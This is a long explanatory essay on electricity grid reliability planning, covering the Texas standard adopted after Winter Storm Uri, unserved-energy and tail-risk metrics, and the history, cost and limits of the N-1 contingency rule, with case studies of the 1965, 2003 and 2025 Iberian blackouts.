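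Later planning still gave Winter Storm Uri little weight. For the following winter, ERCOT assumed 8,988 MW of outages at fuel-burning plants, based on an average of the previous three winters that excluded the second half of February 2021 because of the storm's "exceptional impact". ERCOT had some grounds for this, since the state had begun requiring plants to prepare for cold and ERCOT studied extreme scenarios separately. But according to ABC13, a Houston television station, even the worst of those scenarios had only about 10,000 to 19,000 MW of outages, compared with 34,000 MW during Uri. The highest demand ERCOT considered, 72,772 MW, was also below demand during the storm.

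Texas Industrial Energy Consumers argue that Uri was a failure of performance rather than adequacy, because every episode of load shedding since Texas deregulated its market has involved extreme weather and plants that broke down. They have a point about the remedy, as more plants with the same weakness would add little protection. But a planner who counts a plant's full capacity in weather that would freeze it also overestimates adequacy.

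The inquiry focused on the plants. It recommended rules requiring owners to protect vulnerable components, retrofit units to operate at specified temperatures, and fix the causes of freezing.

### The three limits Texas adopted

The new planning standard came in 2024, in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*. It sets three limits on shortages in which operators have to disconnect customers:

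- **Frequency:** no more than 0.1 events a year on average.
- **Duration:** less than 12 hours for any event.
- **Magnitude:** less load shed in any hour than utilities can safely rotate among their customers.

The limits on the length and size of a shortage each have an exceedance tolerance of 1 percent, the largest share of simulations that may contain an event over the limit. If a planner simulates 10,000 separate years, up to 100 may contain a shortage that is too long, and up to 100 may contain one that is too large. *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy* (Warnken, 2024), a presentation by ERCOT's director of resource adequacy, compares this to allowing such an event on one day in 100 years.

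The duration limit is a policy judgment about how long customers should have to go without power, while the magnitude limit has a physical basis and ERCOT has to work it out each year with the companies that operate the power lines. ERCOT (2026) proposed 13,988 MW for 2026. At its worst, Winter Storm Uri required power cuts 43 percent larger than that, and King and colleagues describe how rolling blackouts turned into outages lasting days.

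At least once every three years, ERCOT must test the current grid and the grid it expects three years later. If either fails, ERCOT has to propose changes to the electricity market and estimate their cost. An independent monitor reviews the proposals, and the commission then decides whether to do anything, so failing the written standard does not automatically require a fix.

### Objections and a delayed first test

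Many Texas cities opposed the standard as first proposed, arguing that it might be unattainable, that its benefits were unproven and its costs uncertain, and that the result would depend on modeling assumptions. Arnett describes their position in *Public Utility Commission Establishes the ERCOT Reliability Standard*, an article from a law firm on the cities' side.

The original proposal had an exceedance tolerance of 0.25 percent for magnitude. To meet it, the grid could have had shortages only once in 27 years, which would have made the one-in-ten limit irrelevant. Generating companies, which would have earned more under a stricter standard, wanted tight tolerances and automatic market changes if the grid failed. The commission chose a 1 percent tolerance and rejected the automatic changes. Arnett quotes the commission's staff as wanting to avoid "expensive outcomes driven solely by modeling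 assumptions".

The cities were right that assumptions matter, especially in the tail of the distribution. If ERCOT used 40 equally weighted weather years, the number in Carden and colleagues' case study, 2021's weather would account for 2.5 percent of simulations. Texas would fail the duration test if more than two in five of the 2021 simulations produced a shortage that was too long, even if no other year's weather did. The result could therefore depend largely on how well planners think plants would now cope with another storm like Uri.

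ERCOT and other parties had this kind of dispute over the commission's winter rules for power plants. In earlier studies, ERCOT had assumed that the rules would prevent 85 percent of weather-related outages. It now proposed to assume that they would become less effective in extreme cold. By ERCOT's count, seven of the 12 parties that commented opposed the change. A few wanted to raise the 85 percent figure, possibly to 95 percent, which would remove two-thirds of the remaining weather-related outages from the model. Most of the parties that commented on a proposal to give recent weather years more weight opposed that too. One party wanted ERCOT to adjust the number of extreme events by hand if necessary, because such events could skew the results.

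The objection about cost is unresolved. ERCOT (2024) reports that the commission set the value of lost load at $35,000 per megawatt-hour for planning, after a customer survey. Regulators can use this value to judge whether a proposed fix is worth its cost, but the rule doesn't call for fixes or cost estimates until an assessment has found a failure.

The first assessment was due to begin in 2026, but a dispute over future demand delayed it. Using its usual method, ERCOT had forecast roughly 368,000 MW of potential load, nearly five times the demand during Uri, and few market participants found this credible. In June the commission told ERCOT to use a figure based on data centers and other large projects whose plans were further along. ERCOT (2026) did not expect to have that figure until mid-August. Walton (2026) then reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit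 by December* that a pause on connecting new data centers could also affect the forecast and the assessment, which was still to come in late August.

### Limiting unserved energy

A simpler way to account for size and duration is to limit the energy that customers go without. Australia's national electricity market does this by limiting expected unserved energy (EUE) to 0.002 percent of annual demand in each region, which is also NERC's threshold for high risk. Australia also uses a stricter interim limit of 0.0006 percent for some purposes.

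In the twelve-unit system, a limit on expected unserved energy (EUE) is more sensitive to the cold event than a limit on LOLE. If demand reaches its peak for one hour a day, the cold event raises LOLE about sixfold and EUE thirteenfold, from about 7 to 91 megawatt-hours a year. EUE rises more because shortages caused by the cold average 230 MW, compared with a little over 100 MW for ordinary shortages.

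Texas Industrial Energy Consumers wanted Texas to use EUE because planners can multiply it by the value of lost load and compare the result with the cost of new capacity. The group also cited a 2014 study by Newell and colleagues, which recommended EUE as a share of demand because it allows comparisons between grids of different sizes. ERCOT must report both forms of EUE in its assessments, but the Texas standard doesn't limit either one.

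Warnken explains that EUE is also an average, so it doesn't separate extreme events from mild ones. The Australian limit would allow each customer to lose power for either ten and a half minutes every year or about 17.5 hours once a century. Multiplying EUE by the value of lost load gives both the same cost, unless the planner uses a higher value for long outages.

The losses from Uri suggest that a higher value is appropriate. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by NERC and FERC, estimated that the storm cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. Even if operators had shed the full 20,000 MW for three days, or 1.44 million megawatt-hours, the losses would come to at least $55,000 per megawatt-hour, well above the $35,000 that Texas uses. This comparison is rough because storm damage to local lines also cut off customers.

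### Limiting the worst outcomes

The Texas tolerances address the tail of the distribution, but they limit only how often shortages exceed a threshold. Suppose a planner simulates 10,000 years and the worst 100 each contain one 13-hour outage. The system barely passes the duration test. It would still pass if each of those outages lasted three days, as long as the system stayed within the other limits.

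One remedy is to limit the average outcome in the worst 1 percent of years, a measure known as conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. In the example, outages in those years last an average of 13 hours in the first system and 72 in the second, so a 24-hour limit would allow only the first. A planner could apply the same method to unserved energy, which reflects both the size and duration of outages.

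This measure is also harder to estimate. A simulation of 10,000 years has only 100 years in its worst 1 percent, and many of those may repeat the same few episodes of real weather with different breakdowns. The average would also depend on the recovery times assumed for frozen plants and gas wells. Those times matter much less if the planner only has to know whether an outage lasted more than 12 hours. Before 2021, Texas planners had no outage as long or as large as Uri's from which to estimate them, and Uri's is still the only one.

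## How the N-1 rule works and where it came from

The N-1 rule requires a grid to keep working within its limits after the unplanned loss of any one component (a "contingency"). The name refers to the N-1 components that remain when a grid with N components loses one. Most of the world's power systems follow this rule, according to *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018).

### Two lines and a town

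Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, feed a town that uses 150 MW. Normally each line carries 75 MW. If one fails, all 150 MW immediately shifts to the other. That line overheats and sags, or a relay disconnects it, and the town loses power. This system isn't N-1 secure, even though it works when both lines are intact.

The operator has to deal with this before a line fails, because there may be no time afterwards. One option is to hold the total flow to 100 MW and run power plants in the town for the other 50 MW, even if their electricity costs more. Another is to build a third line, so that each line normally carries 50 MW and, if one fails, the other two carry 75 MW each.

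For n identical lines side by side, the rule allows:

secure flow = (n − 1) × capacity of one line

Two lines can therefore carry half of their combined capacity, three can carry two-thirds, and five can carry four-fifths. In a real network, power divides among the lines according to their electrical properties rather than their capacity, so one line may reach its limit before the others reach theirs.

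The limit can also depend on time, because many lines can safely carry extra power for a short while. If each of the town's two lines could carry 120 MW for half an hour, the operator could let 120 MW flow in normal conditions, as long as local plants could replace 20 MW within that half hour. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, the current planning standard, allows such adjustments if operators can make them in time.

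If the town had only one line, losing that line would black it out without breaking the rule, because planners may accept the loss of customers whose only connection runs through the failed equipment. N-1 limits how far the failure can spread beyond those customers.

### Contingency analysis

Engineers apply the same test to a whole grid through contingency analysis. Under NERC's standard, planners must assess their part of the grid every year. They model peak demand one or two years ahead and five years ahead, as well as a period of lower demand. They also vary assumptions, such as the demand forecast or the amount of power crossing the region, to see whether the results change.

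Planners begin by listing failures. They don't have to simulate every one, but they must include those they expect to have the most severe effects and be able to explain their choices. They also have to consult the planners of adjacent systems, because a failure in a neighboring system may overload their own lines.

For each failure, they remove the component from the model, along with anything that protective equipment would automatically disconnect, and recalculate the flows. A quick estimate for a surviving line is:

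flow after = flow before + share × flow on the failed line

In the town with three lines, if one line fails, each of the other two picks up half of its 50 MW and then carries 75 MW instead of 50.

Planners then check the result against thermal, voltage and stability limits. Thermal limits keep lines and transformers from overheating. Voltage limits keep voltage from dropping so far that it could collapse uncontrollably. Stability limits keep generators in step with one another. According to FERC, generators that fall out of step can be damaged, and in extreme cases the grid may split into separate islands, each with its own frequency.

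If the grid fails the test, the planner has to write a plan to fix it. The plan might include a new line, a device that automatically disconnects a generator after a particular failure, or a new operating procedure. Operators run similar checks on the current grid. They can often solve a problem by raising output at some plants and lowering it at others.

After a real failure, operators have 30 minutes to restore the safety margin. *Real-Time Contingency Analysis with Corrective Transmission Switching* (2016) describes two stages. Operators first relieve any overload very quickly, for example by switching a line out of service so power takes a different path. They then use the remaining time to make the grid N-1 secure again, for example by changing how much each plant produces.

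### When two components fail

N-2 means losing two components at once. N-1-1 means losing one, adjusting the grid, and then losing another. Planners treat them separately because the time between the two losses in N-1-1 gives operators a chance to prepare.

Suppose the town with three lines loses one. The other two then carry 75 MW each, so if a second fails, the last one has to carry all 150 MW. NERC's standard lets planners plan to disconnect 50 MW of the town's demand after the second failure, but generally not to disconnect anyone after the first.

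| Event | Can planners rely on load shedding? |
|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer fails | Only in limited circumstances |
| A generator fails, operators adjust, then another component fails | Only in limited circumstances |
| A line fails, operators adjust, then another line fails | Yes |
| Two circuits on the same towers fail together | Yes |
| A fault occurs and a circuit breaker sticks | Usually not at the highest voltages; yes at lower ones |

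The "limited circumstances" were disputed. In 2012, FERC sent back an earlier version of the planning rules and told NERC to revise the provision on load shedding. FERC approved the revised rules in *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013). The revised rules combine qualitative conditions with a firm cap on how much load planners can expect to shed after a single failure.

Planners also have to study extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, a large gas pipeline or several plants in severe weather. If a simulation shows a cascade, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less damaging, but they don't have to adopt any. The shared failures that hit Texas in 2021 were largely of this kind.

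The standard assigns no probabilities to these events, though the categories seem to reflect a rough sense of how likely they are. Generators break down often, so a second failure while one is out is fairly common. Lines are usually more reliable, which may be why planners are allowed to shed load after losing two of them.

### Engineering practice before 1965

By 1965 many utilities were already testing whether their grids could survive single failures. The Federal Power Commission (1965), FERC's predecessor, described how planners simulated a future grid on a computer and checked that it would work with equipment out of service. They then tested "more severe but credible incidents", and seem to have relied on judgment to decide which were credible. They tried to keep the number of cases small because simulating the first seconds after a failure was so complicated.

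Some grids could already withstand large losses. In January 1964, wind blew sheet metal into a substation in Kentucky and cut off a plant that was producing 1,250 MW. Neighboring systems immediately replaced most of that power, and only a small amount of industrial load lost service. On January 28, 1965, Florida Power Corporation lost generation equal to about half of its load. With help from its neighbors, it kept supplying everyone except one industrial customer, which had agreed to accept interruptions.

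Other grids were more fragile. On the same day as the Florida failure, a loose connection in a relay circuit at a South Dakota power plant started a blackout that affected about 2 million customers across most of Iowa and parts of five other states.

### The blackout of November 9, 1965

The Northeast blackout began with a protective relay on one of the five lines carrying power north toward Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. In 1956 the plant had lost all its output when a circuit breaker failed to open. Its owner, Ontario Hydro, later reviewed its backup protection and in 1963 changed the relays on the five lines so that they would disconnect a line if other equipment failed to clear a fault.

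To detect distant faults, each relay had to trip at about 375 MW, well below what its line could carry. This caused no trouble in 1963, when flows were much lower. By November 1965, Ontario was importing more power because of outages at another plant, and the average flow on one line had reached 356 MW. The system's operators didn't know about the 375 MW setting.

At 5:16:11 p.m., a normal fluctuation raised the flow on that line to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected it. The five lines had together been carrying about 1,500 MW to the Toronto area, so the remaining four were left with about 375 MW each, which was the relay setting. They disconnected within about two and a half seconds.

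So the system wasn't N-1 secure, but a simulation might have missed the problem. The four remaining lines would have appeared safe to an engineer who compared the flows with the capacity of the wires but didn't know the relay settings. NERC's standard now requires planners to simulate lines disconnecting when flows exceed such settings.

The 1,500 MW could only flow south, into New York. Within four seconds of the first relay's operation, the power system covering Ontario, New York and most of New England had split into four islands. Albany, New York City and New England still had power, but the island that included them was short by about 1,100 MW. Its running plants had about 1,650 MW in reserve, more than the shortfall, but most were steam plants and couldn't raise their output fast enough. One New York City generator held about 350 MW of the reserve and had raised its output by only 110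 MW when the system collapsed.

Frequency fell, and operators shut down plants to protect them from damage. Most of southern New York and lower New England was dark about 12 minutes after the first line disconnected. The blackout affected an estimated 30 million people.

The commission thought that cutting off some customers in time might have kept the power on in the rest of New York City. The operator at Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, had the authority to do this or to disconnect from neighboring systems, but had no instructions on how low the frequency had to fall first. An industry guide adopted in 1964 called for operators to keep systems connected if at all possible, so that the systems could help each other.

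The protection at two plants depended on which failures planners had anticipated. At a New York plant on the St. Lawrence River, they had treated losing the lines to Canada as a reasonable contingency. Automatic equipment disconnected five of the plant's 16 generators, and the others kept supplying nearby factories and the city of Plattsburgh. At the Beck plant in Ontario, nobody had anticipated losing all five lines at once, and the plant had no relays to disconnect its generators if that happened.

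The commission recommended tougher assumptions about which incidents were credible and frequent checks of relay settings. It also wanted neighboring utilities to plan together, because one company's relay setting could be disastrous for all of them. It said reliability should get "heavy weighting" when it conflicted with cost. It didn't set an acceptable probability of another blackout, though it considered the chance of one remote.

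### Voluntary rules among neighbors

The commission could encourage companies to coordinate but had no specific responsibility for the reliability of their service. A 1967 bill proposed a council to coordinate the companies. NERC's *Milestones* says that Congress did not enact the bill, but that the bill helped prompt the industry to create its own council. The industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, as NERC was then called, on June 1, 1968, with nine regional organizations under it.

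NERC maintained planning guides, while a separate industry committee kept the criteria for daily operations until it joined NERC in 1980. *Reliability criteria for system dynamic performance* (Anderson, 1977) reports that by January 1976 engineers were reviewing the design criteria that NERC and the regional councils had set.

Compliance was voluntary, and FERC attributes it to reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest. A utility had reason to care about its neighbors' precautions, since a failure on their lines could shut down its own plants, but it had limited means of checking them. *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (2013) points out that hundreds of organizations run parts of each large American grid and none of them knows the state of the whole. With a common rule, each company at least knew what the others were supposed to have prepared for.

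But a company could gain by ignoring the rule. In the town with two lines, an operator who let 150 MW flow instead of 100 could sell an extra 50 MW in normal conditions, while neighbors would bear some of the added risk. The incentive to do this grew as companies that had cooperated began to compete.

Pressure for binding rules built up slowly:

- In 1977, lightning struck two lines on a common tower and started a blackout that affected nine million people in New York City. Congress then let the federal government propose voluntary standards, but it never used that power.
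- In 1992, NERC's board said for the first time that compliance should be mandatory.
- After two large western blackouts in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules.
- In 1997, a government task force and a panel formed by NERC both concluded that an increasingly competitive market needed mandatory rules, and that this would take federal legislation.

Ontario made NERC's rules mandatory in 2002, but in the United States they were still voluntary when the next big blackout came.

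### The 2003 blackout and mandatory standards

A grid stays N-1 secure only if operators notice each failure and restore the margin before the next one. On August 14, 2003, a generating plant near Cleveland disconnected and lines began sagging into trees, but Ohio's operators had no working alarm to alert them to how much they had lost. The resulting cascade cut 61,800 MW of load. FERC gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the U.S. cost.

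According to NERC, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the most important step was for the US government to make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable. This was one of 46 recommendations, and FERC notes that such a law would make many of the others easier to carry out.

NERC had already begun turning its guides into requirements that an auditor could measure. Its board adopted the first 90 in February 2005, while compliance was still voluntary. In August, the Energy Policy Act created a way to make them legally binding. The act defined reliable operation as keeping equipment within thermal, voltage and stability limits so that a sudden disturbance or an unexpected failure won't cause a cascade. Engineers check those same limits in contingency analysis. The definition doesn't give an acceptable frequency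 of blackouts.

FERC certified NERC to write and enforce the standards in 2006. In March 2007, it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, and those 83 became mandatory that June. FERC describes the proposed standards as largely a repackaging of the old voluntary rules. The law therefore changed the consequences of breaking the rules much more than their content, and NERC didn't have to derive N-1 from an estimate of costs and benefits before enforcing it.

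### Why the rule survived without a probability

Grid operators use the N-1 rule partly because engineers can check it. The general form of the rule, N-k, requires a grid to survive the loss of any k components or fewer. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to simulate, but 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three. *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion* (2026) attributes the wide use of N-1 to its computational simplicity.

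Neighboring planners can also check each other's work. NERC requires them to share their results within 90 days and to answer written comments within another 90. If two planners disagree about whether a line would overload, they can compare models and rerun the simulation. To settle whether the chance of a cascade is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, they would also have to agree on failure rates, including rates for combinations of failures that may never have happened.

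European operators also use N-1. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) notes that control areas interpret the rule slightly differently, and that operators apply it to everything from long-term expansion to real-time decisions. Researchers have repeatedly proposed probabilistic replacements, but grid operators and regulators had accepted none of them by 2016. Poor data and the amount of computing required were among the obstacles. Researchers also lacked a good way to measure the benefit of abandoning N-1, or to divide the costs of security and outages among regions and customers.

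## Whether N-1 prevents large blackouts and justifies its cost

Researchers keep proposing replacements for N-1 for two reasons. The rule does not account for how likely a failure is or how much harm it would do, so operators may pay too much to guard against it. Large blackouts also usually involve many failures, while the rule covers only one at a time.

### The price of guarding against one failure

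The town in the earlier example has two 100 MW lines and 150 MW of demand. Suppose one of the lines fails about once a century and takes five hours to repair. If the operator can disconnect 50 MW of demand before the other line overheats, customers lose 250 MWh a century, or 2.5 MWh a year. At $20,000 per MWh, the expected loss is $50,000 a year.

N-1 forbids this arrangement, so the town needs a third line or 50 MW from local plants. At a 7.5 percent return, avoiding $50,000 a year in outage costs would justify spending about $670,000, which buys very little high-voltage line. Local plants are no better value. If the town uses 150 MW all year, they have to supply 438,000 MWh a year, so they cost more than the outages they prevent if their power is more than about 11 cents per MWh above the price of imports.

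The answer can change if the failure spreads. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the operator reacts too slowly and the failure sets off a blackout costing $5 billion, near the low end of FERC's range for the 2003 blackout. That adds $500,000 a year to the expected loss, ten times the local damage. If the chance is one in a thousand, it adds only $50,000. The operator can't learn from experience which probability is right, because the initial failure happens once a century.

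### Comparisons with probabilistic rules

Ovaere and Proost (2016), in *Electricity transmission reliability*, study a similar problem with two regions joined by four identical lines. N-1 lets the operator use 75 percent of the lines' combined capacity, whatever the weather or the price of power. Ovaere and Proost instead look for the flow that maximizes the benefit from trade minus the expected cost of outages. They include the chance of a wider blackout, which rises with the size of the overload.

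In their example, each line is out of service 0.02 percent of the time, lost load costs €5,000 per MWh and a blackout costs €100 million an hour. The best flow is 81 percent of capacity, and the net benefit is 3 percent higher than under N-1. Other studies they cite, all on small test grids, found gains of 0.3 to 7.1 percent.

An operator could easily lose more than this by getting the inputs wrong. In Ovaere and Proost's equations, the higher flow is worth about €420 an hour more than the N-1 flow. But N-1 does better if a blackout costs more than about €230 million an hour, and at €1 billion an hour the higher flow loses about €2,600 an hour. These costs are within the range of real estimates. FERC's figures for the 2003 blackout come to between $170 million and $420 million an hour when spread over one day.

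A probabilistic rule can also be stricter than N-1. Strbac (2009), in *Modelling and analysis in support of the fundamental review of GB SQSS*, a presentation on Britain's transmission standard, used two invented regions that closely resemble Scotland and England. Four circuits of 1.7 GW each connect them, with two circuits on each set of towers. The most economical transfer was 6.1 GW in fair weather and 4.4 GW in bad weather, when failures were assumed to be 32 times as likely. Both figures include 1 GW that automatic equipment could remove after a failure by disconnecting generators. Subtracting it leaves 5.1 GW in fair weather, which three circuits can carry, and 3.4 GW in bad weather, which two can carry. The operator would therefore be preparing to lose one circuit in fair weather and two in bad weather, and a fixed limit would sometimes be too strict and sometimes too loose.

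The largest estimated savings from relaxing N-1 are in local networks. *Review of Distribution Network Security Standards* (Strbac, Djapic and colleagues, 2015) estimated that relaxing it on Britain's distribution networks could save as much as £4 billion to £7 billion by 2030 if electric heating and transport greatly increased demand. It also calculated that upgrading some very reliable networks from slightly below N-1 to full compliance would be justified only if customers valued electricity at £3.6 million to £64.9 million per MWh, at least 200 times the £17,000 that the government uses.

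But they found that new networks should often have more redundancy than the standard requires. Larger cables save enough energy to justify their price even without the added redundancy, and their spare capacity makes backup connections cheap. The case for relaxing N-1 therefore applies mainly to postponing upgrades to existing networks. It is stronger for local networks than for the main grid, because a local failure is much less likely to black out a whole region.

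Britain has been slow to act on this. *Future of Security of Supply* (Troshka, 2026), a review for National Grid's distribution business, found that the main planning standard still rests on assumptions from the 1970s. It recommended fixing the existing standard first and "potentially" adopting probabilistic planning later. National Grid's full report cites the Australian state of Victoria as an example of probabilistic planning.

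### What happened when grid operators tested the alternative

Seven European grid operators and 12 universities and research centers tested probabilistic rules in a four-year project called GARPUR. The project's *A New Approach to Reliable and Affordable Electricity Supply in Europe* (2017) describes an investment decision in which the more secure option cost far more than the outages it would prevent. Choosing the cheaper option saved about 25 percent, or €130 million. In part of Norway, researchers found that raising the limits on power flows would significantly reduce the cost of electricity without much change in the expected cost of outages.

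The French grid operator, RTE, ran a more direct comparison on a congested corridor in the southeast of the country, using data from 2013. Its engineers simulated four strategies:

- making no preparations for failures;
- applying N-1 strictly, so that operators always act before a failure;
- weighing the cost of acting in advance against the risk of waiting, for single failures only;
- doing the same for single failures and some double failures.

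The third strategy was nearly as reliable as strict N-1 and cost less. Adding double failures raised the cost with little benefit. Tournebise reports in *Comparison of N-1 and the probabilistic approach* that the third strategy came close to N-1 when the engineers multiplied the failure rates by ten to represent bad weather.

The engineers didn't consider this conclusive. Their results were highly sensitive to the cost of a blackout, the failure rates, and the chance that an operator's response to a failure would fail. GARPUR's *Results from pilot testing using the quantification platform prototype* (2017) adds that the model assumed any failed response would cause a blackout, which the engineers thought too extreme. The model also left out reactive power and the grid's behavior in the first moments after a failure, both of which can matter greatly in a real cascade.

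### Why large blackouts are more common than chance suggests

The other complaint about N-1 starts from the sizes of past blackouts, which have a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but much more common than in familiar distributions such as the bell curve. One example is a power law:

P(blackout larger than x) ∝ x^(−a)

Suppose one blackout in ten exceeds 1,000 MW. Under a power law with a = 1, one in a hundred exceeds 10,000 MW. If the probability instead fell exponentially with size, the share would be one in ten billion.

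Some blackouts exceed 10,000 MW. One in western North America in August 1996 disconnected 30,390 MW, and the 2003 blackout was twice as large. Ren, Dobson and Carreras write in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (2008) that the computer model they use roughly reproduces the distribution of blackout sizes in North America. According to *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), a model of this kind can produce a power law.

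With a = 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. Large blackouts therefore cause about as much expected damage as small ones if damage is proportional to size, and more if damage grows faster than size. *Trends in the History of Large Blackouts in the United States* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2008) cites a study of 24,800 customer outages, which found that businesses' costs per kilowatt-hour rose over the first nine hours of an outage and then fell.

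As with the Texas power plants, independent failures can't explain losses this large. Dobson and Carreras describe cascading as the usual mechanism of large blackouts. Failures can also share a cause. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) uses records of outages and storms to show that bad weather makes line failures much more frequent and interacts with cascading.

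The dependence may be hard to see in advance. When lightning struck the British grid in August 2019, a gas plant and an offshore wind farm 200 miles away disconnected. Bialek, in *What do the recent blackouts tell us about the current state*, calls the strike "nothing unusual" but classifies the result as an N-2 event. The wind farm had entered service seven months earlier and had only interim approval under the grid's technical rules. Many small generators then disconnected because the disturbance wrongly triggered their protection.

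Hidden problems with protection are not new. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) examined 11 major North American disturbances and listed relays, poor coordination between relays, and conditions unknown to operators among the recurring factors. Engineers already knew about some of these problems. After the August 1996 blackout, the western reliability council identified a series of technical problems, and the review found that engineers had reported all of them to the council in earlier years.

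### How heavier flows use up spare capacity

*Why Investments Do Not Prevent Blackouts* (Kirschen and Strbac, 2004) argues that adding lines to a grid need not reduce blackouts. Under N-1, an operator who gains capacity can also schedule heavier flows, which use up the margin the new line created.

In the town's case, a third 100 MW line raises the secure flow from 100 to 200 MW. If the operator still sends 100 MW, the town can lose any two lines and keep its full supply. But if the operator uses the new line to import 200 MW of cheap power, the town can again lose only one line without a shortage. Three different pairs of lines could then cause a shortage by failing together, compared with one pair when the town had two lines, so shortages become about three times as likely if the lines fail independently.

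Ovaere and Proost give a larger example in which four lines with a combined capacity of 4,000 MW can carry 3,000 MW under N-1. If traders want to send 4,500 MW, the operator can expand the capacity to 6,000 MW and still run the lines at 75 percent. This investment relieves congestion but does little for reliability. Only capacity beyond 6,000 MW would give the operator a larger margin.

The investment still gives customers cheaper electricity, but a planner shouldn't count the same capacity twice, once for carrying more trade and again for preventing blackouts. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* suggests that heavier use takes up added capacity across whole grids over time. Loading the grid more heavily is economical while blackouts are rare, and companies upgrade it when blackouts become frequent. The grid therefore tends toward a loading at which large cascades are possible.

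Ren and colleagues tested how N-1 affects this process. They used a standard test grid modeled on part of an American utility's network and repeated the following steps:

1. They raised average demand by 0.005 percent and varied it at random around the average.
2. They gave each line a small chance of failing, then recalculated the flows and adjusted the generators, cutting off customers if necessary.
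3. They gave any overloaded line a further chance of failing and repeated the calculation until no more lines failed.
4. They strengthened the grid according to one of two policies.

The N-1 policy was to check the ten most severe single failures and strengthen any line that would overload. The other policy was to wait until a cascade cut off customers and then strengthen the lines that had failed. The simulation ran through 50,000 cascades, and the analysis used the last 30,000, by which time the results had settled into a stable pattern.

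Large blackouts were about equally frequent under the two policies. N-1 prevented some small ones but required about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt delivered. Checking 50 failures instead of 10 barely changed the sizes of blackouts, while checking only one allowed many more small blackouts. Even with N-1, 11.4 percent of the simulated cascades cut off some customers, and the largest likely cascade cut off about a fifth of demand.

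This is evidence that N-1 doesn't remove the heavy tail, but not that a grid would be as safe without a reliability policy, because engineers in the alternative case were still learning from every cascade that cut off customers. The comparison may also overstate N-1's cost, because the model's N-1 policy wasn't designed to comply as cheaply as possible. It strengthened the grid very unevenly, leaving some lines loaded to 10 percent of their limit and others to 95 percent. The model also left out voltage problems, faulty protection and operators' mistakes, although Ren and colleagues expect similar results from more detailed models.

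### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring supply took almost 16 hours in Spain and about 12 in Portugal. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the official inquiry under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

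Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without delivering any net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

Earlier that day, power and voltage on the grid had swung repeatedly. Operators damped these oscillations by following a protocol agreed between France and Spain. But the protocol also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range.

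At 12:32:57, 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in the province of Granada. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and within another second 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic load shedding couldn't stop the collapse. Load shedding helps when there is too little generation, but here disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines and tended to raise the voltage further.

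The initial loss was only about 1.4 percent of Spain's load. An N-1 study that looked for overloaded lines and checked whether other plants could replace 355 MW might well have found nothing wrong. ENTSO-E's briefing doesn't report what the operator's N-1 studies had shown that day, but it identifies several weaknesses that a study would have had to model:

- **Protection settings.** Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, notes that plants could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin. Many plants' settings also departed from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid.
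- **Wind and solar plants.** Many kept a fixed ratio between active and reactive power, so they didn't respond when the voltage changed. EPRI (2025) reports that Spain had required them to be able to control voltage for many years but had not used the capability. The grid operator planned to start in the last quarter of 2025.
- **Conventional plants.** Some didn't follow their reactive power targets as closely as the rules required, and there was no financial penalty for this.
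- **Shunt reactors.** Operators had to connect them by hand. About 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

If the later disconnections followed from the first, Spain wasn't N-1 secure that afternoon, because the rule covers voltage as well as overloads. A better study could in principle have found this, as it could have found the relay setting that started the 1965 blackout. But engineers would have needed accurate information about equipment owned by many companies, and some of that equipment wasn't working as the rules assumed.

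Building more lines would probably not have prevented the Iberian blackout. Damian Cortinas, who chaired ENTSO-E's board, said in an interview that doubling Spain and Portugal's connections to other countries would not have stopped it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*. More lines can even make high voltage worse if they share the same amount of power, because each line is then more lightly loaded. ENTSO-E's recommendations focus on voltage control, protection settings, monitoring and better coordination.

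### The case for a simple rule

Supporters of N-1 only need to show that operators don't yet have a better rule they can use, even if N-1 doesn't prevent every large blackout. The French test shows how difficult it would be to run a probabilistic alternative in a control room. The engineers started with 22 single failures, which gave 231 possible pairs and 1,540 sets of three. To make the calculations manageable, they cut these to 10 single failures, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. They also reported results for only ten representative hours out of 250 with congestion. An operator who has 30 minutes to restore security after a failure needs a much faster tool.

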